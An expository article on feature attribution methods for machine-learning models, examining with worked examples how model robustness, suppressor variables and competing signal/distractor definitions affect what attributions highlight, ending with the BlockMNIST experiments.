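# Feature attributions on robust and non-robust models: signal and distractor features

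## What feature attributions claim, and the kinds of robustness involved

A feature attribution is a set of scores that rate how important each feature of an input was to a machine-learning model's prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. People use attributions to check what a model relies on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some of which come from a cancer centre that puts a timestamp in the corner. The network can score well by reading the timestamp, and an attribution that rates the corner as important would reveal that it does so.

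On many models, though, attribution methods also assign importance to parts of the input that carry no information about the label, such as empty background. One explanation is that the attributions accurately reflect a model that is not robust, meaning that perturbing or erasing irrelevant features changes its output. If so, the same method should assign less importance to those features on a more robust model.

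### Three features and four sets of scores

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, which is small enough to check by hand. At the input (3, 1, −1) its output is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. The input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, is (1, 2, 3) at every input. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Erasing a feature means replacing it with a fill value and recording how far the output drops.

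| Feature | Value | Input gradient | Gradient times input | Drop when erased to 0 | Drop when erased to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −6 |

All of these columns are correct. The gradient gives the output's rate of change, while erasure gives a difference from some reference input, so its scores depend on the reference chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort.

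Input gradients require the least computation of any attribution, since they need only one backward pass through the network, but they describe the model only very close to the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this limitation with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened there.

Two common methods average gradients over many points. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. If the gradients keep their signs, this amounts to taking the gradient of a smoothed model. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. Its scores add up to the change in output, so on the flattened curve it returns the full 0.993.

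Removal-based scores need no gradient. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records the drop in the model's output. It fails when features can substitute for each other. If the model computes "A or B" and both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and gives A and B one half each.

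A binary mask replaces scores with a yes or no for each feature. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, define it as the smallest set of features that preserves the output:

$$m = \arg\min_{m'} \|m'\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,\| f(m' \odot x + (1-m') \odot q) - f(x) \|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here $m'$ is a string of ones (keep) and zeros (erase), $\|m'\|_0$ counts the ones, and $Q$ is the fill distribution, which supplies the replacement values. In the linear example, with 0 as the fill value and no change in the output allowed, the mask keeps only $x_2$. Erasing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together leaves the output at 2 because their contributions of 3 and −3 cancel. So the mask drops both features, even though erasing either one by itself changes the output more than erasing $x_2$ does.

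### Faithful to the model, or discriminative

An attribution is faithful to the model if it correctly identifies which features the output depends on. It is discriminative if it marks only features that carry information about the label. These requirements can differ even for a model with two features, though the literature often treats them as one.

Let $s$ be a feature of the photographed object that always equals the label, +1 or −1. Let $b$ be a background pixel set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Suppose a trained model computes the score $2s + b$ and predicts the class from its sign. The model is always correct because $b$ is too small to change the sign, but the score still depends on $b$. For an image of the positive class, flipping the pixel from +1 to −1 lowers the score from 3 to 1. With the logistic function, the predicted probability of that class falls from 95% to 73%.

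The input gradient is (2, 1). This attribution is faithful because the model's score does depend on the background pixel, but it is not discriminative because it gives that pixel a nonzero value. Scores of (2, 0) would be discriminative but false for this model. Getting an attribution that is both faithful and discriminative requires changing the model. If the score were $2s$, the input gradient would be (2, 0).

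Bhalla and colleagues assume that a feature must help predict the label to be important to a model, and they call attributions unfaithful when they highlight anything else. The two-feature model is a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues are more careful. They note that a model may respond even to a white border added to images at random, but argue that such reliance hurts performance and should fade as the model improves. Their argument holds for the two-feature model's probabilities but not for its accuracy, which is already perfect. It also fails for suppressors, which are independent of the label but improve predictions by letting the model subtract noise from an informative feature.

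A related dispute about SHAP shows that the difference matters on real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, body mass index gets a score of zero. If it fills them in from their distribution given the known features, body mass index gets credit because it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues call the first version true to the model and the second true to the data. They recommend the first for cases such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. In a test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, the second version recovered more of the 40 from a sparse model than the first did. Recent work such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still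 treats the tension between the two as unresolved.

"True to the data" is not quite the same as "discriminative", since both versions explain the output of a trained model. The second half of the gene experiment bears more directly on robustness. Chen and colleagues kept the attribution method the same but trained a different model, an Elastic Net, whose penalty shares weight among correlated genes, and this change in the model spread the attribution across those genes.

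*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by including the model's training in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within some tolerance, and the model must have been trained on such interventions. By that standard, erasure scores are not faithful for a model that was never trained on erased inputs, however carefully they are computed.

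### Three kinds of robustness in a model

"Robust" can mean at least three things here, and how robust a model is can differ by large factors between them. For example, suppose the background is spread over 10,000 pixels, each +1 or −1 at random, and the score is $10s + 0.01(b_1 + \dots + b_{10000})$. The background pixels mostly cancel, typically changing the score by about 1, so the model almost never errs.

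- Small worst-case perturbations. An adversary may shift every feature by at most 0.1. Pushing all the background pixels against the label moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, which cancels the signal. Shifting $s$ as well takes off another 1, and the typical image lands in the wrong class.
- Random noise. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each background pixel mostly cancels, and moves the score by about 0.1. That is a hundredth of what the adversary achieves with shifts of the same size.
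- Erasure of chosen features. Painting the whole background grey (0) moves the score by about 1. Painting it white (+1) lifts the background's contribution to 100, and every image lands in the positive class.

Erasure robustness thus requires a model's output to stay stable when a particular fill replaces particular features. Bhalla and colleagues stress that this differs from classical robustness, which requires the output to change little under small changes to all features. Erasure robustness covers large changes, but only to the irrelevant features, and the model may still react to changes in the others.

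Their own results suggest that training for one kind of robustness does not reliably produce another. They tuned image classifiers to withstand erasure, then tested them under Gaussian noise, which the training had not included. On digits over coloured backgrounds, with noise of standard deviation 1, the tuned model was 61% accurate and the original 18%. On photographs of faces, classified by hair colour, the tuned model was more accurate under weaker noise, but at standard deviation 1 it scored 34% and the original 44%. With three hair colours to choose from, neither figure is far from chance, so the reversal is weak evidence.

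The standard way to produce the worst-case kind is adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\epsilon$ for the budget. In practice the inner maximum is only approximate. For each batch of training inputs, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves the input a step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the total change back into the budget, and repeats this a few times. Then it updates the weights on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. In the 10,000-pixel model this puts heavy pressure on the background weights, which together cost 10 points of margin and contribute nothing. Shrinking them also helps against the white background here, because the model is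 linear. A deep network offers no such guarantee: a white background can change a pixel by 2, twenty times the budget of 0.1.

The stability of the explanation itself, meaning how much the scores change between similar inputs, is a separate property. Sarpong and Commey give the usual measure, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the attribution within a given distance of the input. The 10,000-pixel model is fragile, but the max-sensitivity of its gradient is exactly zero because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

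An attribution can also change while the prediction stays the same. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) show an attack that adds noise too faint for people to notice. The network still predicts "abacus", but the attribution map no longer has anything to do with an abacus. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that, in practice, tests of explanation stability confuse the explanation's robustness with the model's, because they take their notion of "similar inputs" from adversarial robustness and so also measure the model's fragility.

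### The claim under test

The signal is the part of the input that carries the information about the label, and the distractor is the part that carries none. The claim is that attributions can single out the signal only if the model is insensitive to changes in the distractor. Bhalla and colleagues identify a lack of this robustness, especially robustness to erasure, as a key reason why attributions highlight the wrong features.

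Insensitivity to the distractor is necessary but not sufficient for attributions to identify the signal. A model with a constant output is insensitive to everything, and its attributions are blank. The model must also respond to all of the signal, so Bhalla and colleagues assume a Bayes optimal predictor, which outputs the true probability of each label given the input.

Bayes optimality alone does not stop a model from depending on a distractor. The true probability cannot depend on a distractor, but it is defined only for inputs that can occur. In the two-feature example, $b$ is always +1 or −1. A predictor that uses $s$ correctly in all those cases but predicts the negative class whenever $b$ is 0 is Bayes optimal, yet erasing the pixel to grey flips its prediction for every positive image. Gradients have the same problem, because the derivative with respect to $b$ depends on values such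 as 1.001 that never appear in the data. Some property other than good prediction has to constrain the model on such inputs, and robustness is the candidate.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of the claim for binary masks and data in which no part of the signal duplicates another. Their proof helps less than it seems to, because they define a robust model as one whose masks are smallest under the chosen fill distribution, which makes robustness a property of the attributions by definition. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a model whose output barely changes under erasure also yields attributions confined to the signal.

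Such an experiment needs data whose informative features are known. In natural data such as ordinary photographs, three cases look alike when an attribution marks the background: the method may be wrong, the model may be responding to an uninformative background, or the background may carry information that nobody had noticed, as sand can in photographs of camels.

Zhou and colleagues rule out the last possibility through the design of their dataset. They assign labels to bird photographs at random and then alter only the images of one class, for instance by adding a watermark. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a model with high accuracy must be using it. For models with over 95% accuracy, they expected close to 100% of the total attribution, counted in absolute values, to fall on the altered region. None of the five methods they tried did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing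 69% of the attribution on the altered region on average when that region covered 40% of the image.

High accuracy shows that a model uses the informative region, but not that it ignores everything else. For example, the score $2s + b$ is always right, yet a faithful gradient puts only 67% of its total on the signal. In the 10,000-pixel model the share is 9%. A low share may therefore mean a bad attribution method or a model that depends on the distractor, and the claim about robustness depends on which. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly objects that perfect accuracy does not establish that a model has learned the true labelling rule, and proposes designing the network by hand as well as the data. This makes the model's dependencies known, but hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones, as *AttributionLab* concedes. With a trained network, the remaining option is to measure how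 much its output changes when only the distractor changes, and compare that with the attributions.

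## Two channels with shared noise: what counts as signal and as distractor

Measuring how a model reacts to changes in the distractor requires knowing which features are the distractor. Published definitions disagree about this when features share noise, and two features are enough to show it:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d$ is noise independent of the label. Two microphones would record something like this if one stood in front of a speaker and the other beside a humming machine, and the hum reached both. In the calculations that follow, $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, so its standard deviation is twice the size of the label.

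The feature $x_2$ is a suppressor because it carries no information about the label on its own but improves predictions made from $x_1$. The sign of $x_1$ alone gives the correct label 69% of the time, while $x_1 - x_2 = s$ always gives the correct label.

Suppressors occur in ordinary data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may predict the disease better if it corrects for age. The background of a photograph can also be a suppressor. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe how a network could use background pixels that record the lighting to normalise the brightness of the image.

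### What attribution methods do with a suppressor

The exact linear solution has weights (1, −1), so the two features are equally important by input gradient. Other methods also give the suppressor, $x_2$, a nonzero score. For the input (4, 3), where $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the scores are 4 and −3 under gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero, erasure to zero, and SHAP with missing features filled in independently of the known ones. SHAP with missing features drawn from the conditional distribution gives 0.88 to $x_1$ and 0.12 to $x_2$. The suppressor's share is smaller but not zero, because $x_2$ helps determine the label once $x_1$ is known.

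*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a range of popular methods on a similar problem, with two classes and two features whose normally distributed noise is correlated. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already shown the same for SHAP, for permutation importance (which shuffles one feature across the dataset and records the loss in accuracy) and for two methods that propagate scores backwards through a network. According to that paper, however, the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

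The suppressor's weight can be much larger than the informative feature's. If the noise were ten times stronger in the first channel, so that $x_1 = s + 10d$, the exact solution would be (1, −10). The second feature would then appear ten times as important as the first by gradient magnitude, even though it is independent of the label.

### Weights and patterns

The standard remedy for linear models comes from research on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, separated two things that are easy to confuse. A model's weights describe how to extract the label from the features. Its activation pattern describes where the extracted quantity shows up in the features. For a single output $\hat{y} = w^\top x$, the pattern is

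$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x, \hat{y}]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat{y}]} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the two-channel example, $x_1$ has variance 5, $x_2$ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. So the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor drops out.

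Later brain research uses the same distinction. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* explains that an electrode can get a large weight because it picks up the activity of interest or because it picks up noise that the decoder has to remove. The weights are therefore hard to read as a map of the brain. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies the 2014 formula to its decoders' weights to find out which areas of the cortex contributed.

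Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, took the idea to deep networks, starting from the same two channels. They write the input as a sum of two vectors:

$$x = a_s\, s + a_d\, d, \qquad a_s = (1, 0), \quad a_d = (1, 1)$$

The weights must satisfy $w^\top a_d = 0$ to cancel the noise and $w^\top a_s = 1$ to return the label. With two features, the first condition already fixes the line along which the weights lie, so they have to rotate with the distractor direction. A change in the signal direction only requires rescaling the weights or flipping their sign. The gradient's direction therefore mostly reflects the distractor.

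This holds for noise that the channels share. If each channel had independent noise of equal strength, no choice of weights could cancel it. The shortest weight vector that returns the label would then point along the signal, so the gradient and the pattern would point in the same direction.

The weights alone do not determine the signal direction. With weights (1, −1), the inputs (1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, 1) all give an output of 1. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal from data. They subtract the estimated signal from the input and check how well a linear function of the remainder can predict the output. If the estimate is good, no such function can predict it.

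For rectified units, which output zero when their input is negative, one pattern is computed for the inputs that activate the unit and another for the rest. PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass for the gradient with the patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution uses the product of weight and pattern, which is (1, 0) in the two-channel example.

They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. In the higher layers, the weights were hardly better than random directions as estimates of what each unit detects, while the learned patterns were much better. This is fairly direct evidence that much of the weight in a deep network serves to cancel distractors.

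They also replaced patches of each image with their average colour, starting with those that had the highest attribution. The network's confidence fell fastest when they used PatternAttribution to rank the patches. This is weaker evidence, because confidence can also fall when the erased patch only helped to cancel noise.

Later work found limits to PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, built a small network on the same two channels whose output rises with the signal and then levels off. Integrated Gradients attributed importance to $x_2$. PatternAttribution did not, but it gave $x_1$ a score of zero where the output is flat, because the gradient vanishes there. Averaging PatternAttribution along the path from a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does with the plain gradient, solved both problems in this example. Gjølbye,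 Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on nonlinear benchmarks with suppressors.

### Four definitions on the same two features

Kindermans and colleagues split each input's values into signal and distractor, rather than labeling each feature as one or the other. The input (4, 3) is the sum of the signal (1, 0) and the distractor (3, 3), so $x_1$ contains some of both and $x_2$ contains only distractor.

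Wilming and colleagues instead require attributions to have the statistical association property, which means that a method may give importance to a feature only if that feature statistically depends on the label. A method may therefore give importance to $x_1$ but not to $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of attributions.

Two other definitions sort whole features with a binary mask $m$, where 1 marks signal and 0 marks distractor. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, take the mask with the fewest ones for which the remainder is independent of the label:

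$$p(x \odot (1-m) \mid y) = p(x \odot (1-m))$$

The two channels play the same roles in every input, so we only need to compare fixed masks. An empty mask leaves both features in the remainder, and together they reveal the label. Marking only $x_2$ leaves $x_1$, which is correlated with the label, while marking only $x_1$ leaves $d$, which is independent of the label. So $x_1$ is the signal and $x_2$ is a distractor.

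Bhalla and colleagues have three conditions:

1. The marked features suffice for the label: $p(y \mid x \odot m) = p(y \mid x)$.
2. The remainder is uninformative: $p(y \mid x \odot (1-m)) = p(y)$.
3. Among the masks that satisfy both, $m$ has the fewest ones.

Marking only $x_1$ now fails because $x_1$ does not determine the label without $x_2$, but the two together do. The only mask that works includes both features, so $x_2$ is signal.

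The two papers, which appeared in the same year and share two authors, both describe the signal in words as the discriminative part of the input. Bhalla and colleagues explain "discriminative" as correlated with the label, which $x_2$ is not. The papers disagree because Bhalla and colleagues require the marked features to suffice.

That requirement changes how a model must behave to satisfy the claim about robustness. Under Srinivas and colleagues' mask, a model that is insensitive to the distractor must ignore $x_2$ and can be right at most 69% of the time. Under Bhalla and colleagues' mask, there is no distractor, and an optimal model should respond to both features. Their theorem on recovering the masks is consistent with this, since the mask to recover includes $x_2$.

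All four definitions agree if the noise is independent of both the label and the other features. For example, when $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = d$, only $x_1$ counts as signal under each definition. Experiments that paste an unrelated pattern beside an informative one meet this condition. Ordinary photographs may not, since the same light falls on the object and its background.

### Duplicated features, products, and data without a distractor

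Now suppose both features equal the label, $x_1 = x_2 = s$. Both are signal under all four definitions. The masks have to include both because a feature left out would still reveal the label.

However, a model need not use both. The model $f(x) = x_1$ is always right without using $x_2$, so a faithful attribution is (1, 0), which omits half of the signal. Bhalla and colleagues exclude such data from their theorem by requiring a "non-redundant signal", meaning that dropping the second condition must not allow a smaller mask. Here it does, because one feature is enough to predict the label but the full definition requires two.

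When two features are duplicates, a penalty on squared weights helps the gradient mark both. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) predict equally well, but their squares sum to 1 and ½ respectively, so the penalised model divides its weight equally between the features.

A different problem arises when the label is a product of features. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let the label be $x_1 x_2$. Each feature is independent of the label, but together they determine it. An attribution method that satisfies the statistical association property could not mark either feature as important.

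Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product as an example to argue that judging features one at a time is not enough. Their example fails because it uses values of 0 and 1, and a product of 0s and 1s is correlated with each factor. The argument works with values of +1 and −1.

| Data | Kindermans and colleagues | Statistical association | Srinivas and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues |
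|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$ | direction (1, 0) | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | both |
| $x_1 = x_2 = s$ | direction (1, 1) | both | both | both |
| $s = x_1 x_2$ | none (covariances are zero) | neither | either one | both |

For the product, the mask of Srinivas and colleagues is not unique. Either feature can be marked, because the rest is then independent of the label, but the marked feature is useless without the other. Only the definition of Bhalla and colleagues includes everything a model needs, but it also includes suppressors.

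The conflict also appears in XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that tests attributions on artificial images of Tetris-like block shapes over background noise. In one task, two shapes have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other, so no single pixel of either shape is associated with the label. The benchmark still counts both shapes as the correct answer.

Some datasets have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a blank background, where the whole digit helps predict the label. A corner pixel that is black in every image is technically independent of the label, but it never changes, so it can't show whether a model ignores it.

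They also mention tasks with many diverse classes. If a dataset mixes pictures of nature with pictures of deep space, the background is informative about the class, so no mask can separate out a background that is independent of the label. Even an optimal classifier's gradient may then highlight the entire image.

Shortcut features also count as signal. Bhalla and colleagues say this explicitly about background sand or grass that is correlated with the label. None of the four definitions refers to what people consider relevant.

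### What robustness does to a suppressor

The two-channel example also allows an exact calculation of what happens when a linear model becomes more robust. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $L$ times the squared weights:

$$(1 - w_1)^2 + 4(w_1 + w_2)^2 + L\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

The term $(1 - w_1)^2$ measures how much of the label is missing from the output, and $4(w_1 + w_2)^2$ is the variance of the noise that remains. The penalty is equivalent to adding independent noise of variance $L$ to each feature during training, so a larger $L$ gives a model that is less sensitive to noise. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

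$$w_1 = \frac{4+L}{L^2+9L+4}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{-4}{L^2+9L+4}$$

so the gradient on $x_2$ is $4/(4+L)$ times as large as the gradient on $x_1$.

| Model | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Gradient on $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | Pattern on $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| $L = 1$ | 0.36 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 99% |
| $L = 4$ | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 84% |
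| $L = 20$ | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 73% |
| $x_1$ only, no penalty | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 69% |

Robustness moves the gradient away from the suppressor, but it also increases the squared error. Part of this increase only reflects smaller outputs, which do not change the predicted class, so accuracy is still 99% at $L = 1$. The rest is a real loss in performance, because the model no longer cancels all of the noise.

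The pattern changes in the opposite direction. At $L = 0$ it is zero on the suppressor $x_2$ because the output contains no noise. A more robust model's output contains some of the noise $d$ and is therefore correlated with $x_2$, so the pattern becomes nonzero there. Whether robustness reduces the attribution to the suppressor therefore depends on the attribution method.

Worst-case perturbations give a sharper result. Consider classifiers that predict the sign of $x_1 - r x_2$, with $r$ between 0 and 1, against an adversary who can shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$. For $r$ below 1, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right is

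$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - \epsilon(1+r)}{2(1-r)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\epsilon$ is below ½, this share rises with $r$ and reaches 100% at $r = 1$, so the best classifier keeps the suppressor at full strength. If $\epsilon$ is above ½, the best choice is $r = 0$. With a budget of 0.6, for example, the classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 58% right under attack, and the exact solution gets nothing right. Without an attack, they score 69% and 100%.

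Erasure has a similar drawback. Replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the exact model's output to $x_1$ and lowers its accuracy to 69%. A model cannot use $x_2$ if its output stays the same whatever value replaces $x_2$.

These figures contradict part of Srinivas and colleagues' argument about robust linear models. They claim that minimising squared error forces the weight of any feature uncorrelated with the label to zero. Here, setting that weight to zero raises the error from 0 to 0.80. They also need to assume that the feature is uncorrelated with the other features. Their theorem that the gradients of optimal classifiers lie on the signal has a similar gap, because the optimal classifier in this example needs $x_2$.

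### The case for marking suppressors

One could reply that the exact model uses $x_2$, so an attribution that marks it is faithful to the model. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses $x_2$, since deleting it would be a serious mistake.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, but they object to what people infer from it. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a correlation between sex and job performance, or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. The developer cannot tell which from the weight alone, and the two cases call for different responses.

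The microphone example also raises the question of what "using a feature" means. If the machine gets louder, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output does not change. The model depends on the number in the second channel but not on the hum that produced it. The gradient (1, −1) shows this, since its entries cancel when both features rise by the same amount, but a reader who looks only at the score for $x_2$ will miss it.

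Common faithfulness tests cannot settle which features count as signal and which as distractors. In these tests, researchers delete the features with high attribution scores and check whether the model's performance drops. Deleting a suppressor lowers performance, so methods that give suppressors high scores do well on the tests.

The reply is correct about the model, and it limits what anyone can conclude when an attribution marks the background. The exact model has no flaw that better training on the same data could remove, yet its faithful attributions mark a feature that is independent of the label. A score on such a feature therefore does not by itself show that the model is fragile.

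### Two recent remedies

PatternLocal, a method by Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the pattern formula to nonlinear models. It first fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one input, as the attribution method LIME does. It then computes the linear model's pattern on real data, giving more weight to examples near that input.

One illustration has three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1 s_2$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the largest score. PatternLocal changes the attribution to a multiple of $(-1, 2, 0)$.

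This result is meant to hold for any local weighting of the data, but its derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which differ from those in a narrow neighbourhood. In the two-channel example, with $s$ drawn from a normal distribution of variance 1 to keep the algebra simple, $x_2$ gets 4% of the score of $x_1$ under a Gaussian weighting of width 10, but 80% at width 1. The correction works only if the neighbourhood is wide enough for the shared noise to show in the covariances.

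Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods on XAI-TRIS, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. Some of the images have smoothed noise, which turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors. PatternLocal came closest to the true shapes when the class depended on the signs of two shapes together. It also beat the other attribution methods when the shapes moved and rotated, but when the images in that task had smoothed noise, simple edge detectors that don't use the network did as well or better.

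Another weakness of the comparison is that every method's settings were tuned on validation images against the known correct answer, which is not available for real data. PatternLocal also needs data close to each input and images that line up with each other, such as medical scans rather than holiday photographs.

Two other properties of patterns matter for judging robustness. First, patterns remove only the noise that the model cancels. For the score $2s + b$, where $b$ is a random background pixel, the pattern is (0.4, 0.2), which shows that the model depends on the background. Second, patterns can mark features that the model doesn't use. If $x_1 = x_2 = s$ and the model is $f(x) = x_1$, the pattern is (1, 1). PatternAttribution avoids this because it multiplies the pattern by the weight, which is zero for $x_2$.

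The method of Martin and Haufe, cc-Shapley, uses knowledge of what causes what. Their example is a patient who ate breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Blood sugar depends on the carbohydrates in the meal and on whether the patient has diabetes:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Breakfast does not affect who has diabetes, but if blood sugar is high, a large breakfast is an alternative explanation, so diabetes becomes less likely. Standard Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. In the two-channel example, $x_1$ is the common effect of the label and the noise.

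Standard Shapley values condition on the other features as observed. cc-Shapley instead treats those features as set by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. A blood sugar reading set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. cc-Shapley credits the benefit of knowing about breakfast to blood sugar, the feature it helps to interpret. For the two channels at (4, 3), cc-Shapley gives 0.88 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Unlike standard Shapley values, these scores don't add up to the output of 1.

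Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. When one feature was mostly a common effect, conditioning on it considerably changed another feature's importance, but intervening on it did not. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this. The differences were smaller in real measurements of eight proteins, for which the true importances are unknown.

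cc-Shapley requires the causal graph, which is rarely available, and training two models for every feature and every set of other features. It also assumes that each feature has a fixed meaning, which pixels do not. A more basic problem for studying robustness is that its scores depend on how features relate to the label in the data, not on the trained model, so a robust classifier and a fragile one trained on the same data get identical scores.

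## BlockMNIST: attributions on a block that carries no label

BlockMNIST is an image dataset in which one half of every image carries no information about the class. That half also contains no noise that a model could use to correct the other half, so suppressors cannot explain an attribution there. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built it from MNIST digits in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block shows the same square with two diagonals in every image. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

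The design imitates two properties of photographs: the object can appear in different places, and the background contains edges like those of the object.

### What the attributions mark

On these images, Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18, which is convolutional, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to all units of the previous layer. They trained each architecture both in the standard way and adversarially, and report 99.99% test accuracy for both ways of training.

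The standard networks had large input gradients in both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks had large gradients only on the digit. Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each test image by gradient magnitude and measured the share of top-ranked pixels that lay in the null block, with cut-offs from 2.5% to 30% of all pixels. This share would be zero if every top-ranked pixel were on the digit, and half if the ranking were random. It was significantly larger for the standard networks than for the adversarially trained ones. The gradient maps showed the same difference when the digits were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten.

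Other attribution methods also marked the null block on the standard networks. Shah and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and two methods that modify the backward pass, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation. On the robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 marked the null block. On the standard ResNet18, that method sometimes marked only the null block.

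### Why the null block lights up

Shah and colleagues explain the result by what they call feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where other images carry the digit. It can arise as follows:

1. The digit may be in either half, so the network needs some weights that read the top half and others that read the bottom half.
2. When the digit is at the bottom, the top weights receive the null pattern. That pattern never changes, so the network can compensate for its effect without switching those weights off.
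3. The top weights therefore still respond to changes. A few digit-like strokes added to the null pattern would move the score.
4. The gradient measures this response, so it is large in the null block.

To test the explanation, Shah and colleagues made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top and the null pattern, still uninformative, is always at the bottom. The gradients of standard ResNet18s and MLPs highlighted the digit and were almost absent from the null block, so the null pattern alone does not produce large gradients.

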